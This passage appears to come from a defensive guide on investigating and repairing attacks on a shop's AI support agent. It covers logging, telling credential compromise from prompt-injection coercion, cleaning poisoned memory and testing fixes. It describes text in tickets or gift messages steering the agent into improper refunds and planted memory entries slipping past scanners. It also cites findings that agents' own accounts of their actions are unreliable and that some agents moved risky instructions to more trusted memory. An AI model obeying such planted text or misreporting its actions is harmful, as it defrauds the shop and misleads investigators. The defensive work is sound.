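David C suggests logging the model's full input and output along with its tool use. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, adds that the record should connect each argument to its source and each result to whatever used it. *Defending AI Systems*, from the industry coalition CoSAI, also includes changes to memory in the log. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the harness is a convenient place to collect all this because the agent's actions pass through it.

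The origin of each part is probably the easiest item to overlook. Without it, the log would show that the agent emailed an order to an address, but not whether that address came from the customer's account or a stranger's ticket.

An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for the record of its tool calls. Durutlic, in *From Alert to Containment*, an article for Zenity, warns that investigators can't trust an agent's account of what happened. That account can also change their conclusions. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) compared two readings of 694 agent runs, one based only on the tool calls and results, and one that added the agent's description of its action. The readings agreed in 642 runs, but in 607 of those neither named a source for the action. Where at least one did, they disagreed in 52 of 87 runs. This doesn't show which reading was right, but it is a good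 reason to start from the calls.

Someone may also have altered the records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the agent OpenClaw, which stores each tool call and its result under a shared identifier in a session record and writes separate log files. A call that appears in the log files but not in the session record suggests tampering. The shop should keep its logs where the agent can't change them. They will contain customers' names and addresses, so it should also restrict who can read them.

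### Responding to each attack

The two attacks require different repairs:

| Task | After a compromise | After a coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Revoke the agent's credentials and isolate its machines | Suspend the capability that the attacker used |
| Find the cause | Look for a flaw, a stolen secret or an altered component | Look for the text that led to the action |
| Remove the cause | Patch the flaw, replace credentials and rebuild from clean copies | Remove the text and anything the agent saved because of it |
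| Repair the damage | Reverse the attacker's changes where possible | Reverse the agent's actions where possible |
| Prevent a repeat | Close the way in | Narrow the permissions |

After a compromise, replacing the model isn't enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends using a protected copy to rebuild everything changeable that the agent loads, including its instructions, plugins, tool descriptions and memory. Before the rebuild, investigators should save the logs and record the state of each part. They must also stop the restored systems from copying the attacker's changes back from one another.

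After a coercion, the shop can usually keep most of the agent running. Durutlic says that containment rarely means turning the agent off. The shop could suspend refunds while the agent continues to answer questions. Investigators can then trace the improper refund's arguments back to the text that supplied them. The same text may be in other tickets, or in a gift message that the agent will read again when someone asks about that order. A search for the exact wording will find copies, and a search for the same payee or email address may find reworded versions.

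If the agent keeps notes, the shop has to check the notes too. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that models sometimes refused a malicious instruction but left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. Some agents removed the instruction themselves, while others moved risky instructions to a more trusted location.

Deleting every entry in an agent's memory would be safe but wasteful, and finding the harmful ones is difficult. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test that planted 30 harmful entries in an agent's memory and scored different ways of removing them. The score combined how much harmful material a method removed, how much useful material it kept and whether the harmful material came back. Doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. Scanning for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the scanner looked for signs of injection and leaked secrets, while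 the planted entries were plausible false statements. Recording where each entry came from and restoring an earlier version worked best. When an entry contained both a harmful instruction and a useful fact, no automatic method could remove the instruction and keep the fact, so a person has to review those cases. In the repair task in *MemSecBench* (2026), the agent also retrieves its memory again to confirm that the unsafe entries are gone.

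The shop may be able to recover an improper refund, but it can't recall an email. If order details have leaked, the shop should tell the affected customers.

The shop also has to check that the repair works, which is harder when the repair depends on the model. Suppose the attack in the original ticket succeeded 10% of the time and the shop rewrites the agent's instructions. Even if the new wording made no difference, the attack would fail in all of 20 test runs with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. It would take 29 runs to bring that probability below 5%. A narrower permission is easier to test because an ordinary program enforces it.

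### When the shop mistakes one attack for the other

Suppose the shop treats a coercion as a compromise, so it replaces the payment key, rebuilds the server and puts the agent back to work. If the steering text is still in an order's gift message, the agent will read it again and make the same improper refund with the new key. Investigators who look only for malware and stolen passwords will find neither, and may end the investigation wrongly believing there was no attack.

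The opposite mistake can do more harm. If a thief has copied the payment key and the shop assumes that a ticket steered the agent, staff will search the tickets, rewrite the instructions and perhaps turn off the refund tool in the harness. None of this stops the thief, who sends requests directly to the payment service.

The shop can often tell coercion from compromise by comparing the payment service's records with the harness's log. A refund with no matching tool call suggests that someone else used the key, or that someone altered the log. If there is a matching call and its arguments came from a ticket, coercion is more likely. But the agent may have made a mistake on an honest ticket, so investigators still have to check whether the customer's claim was true. An incident like the Nx attack, which both stole credentials and steered agents, calls for both responses.

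The shop should suspend automatic refunds at the payment service, rather than in the harness, until the investigators know which attack they are dealing with. That stops the payments whether the requests come from a steered agent or from someone who has stolen the agent's key.
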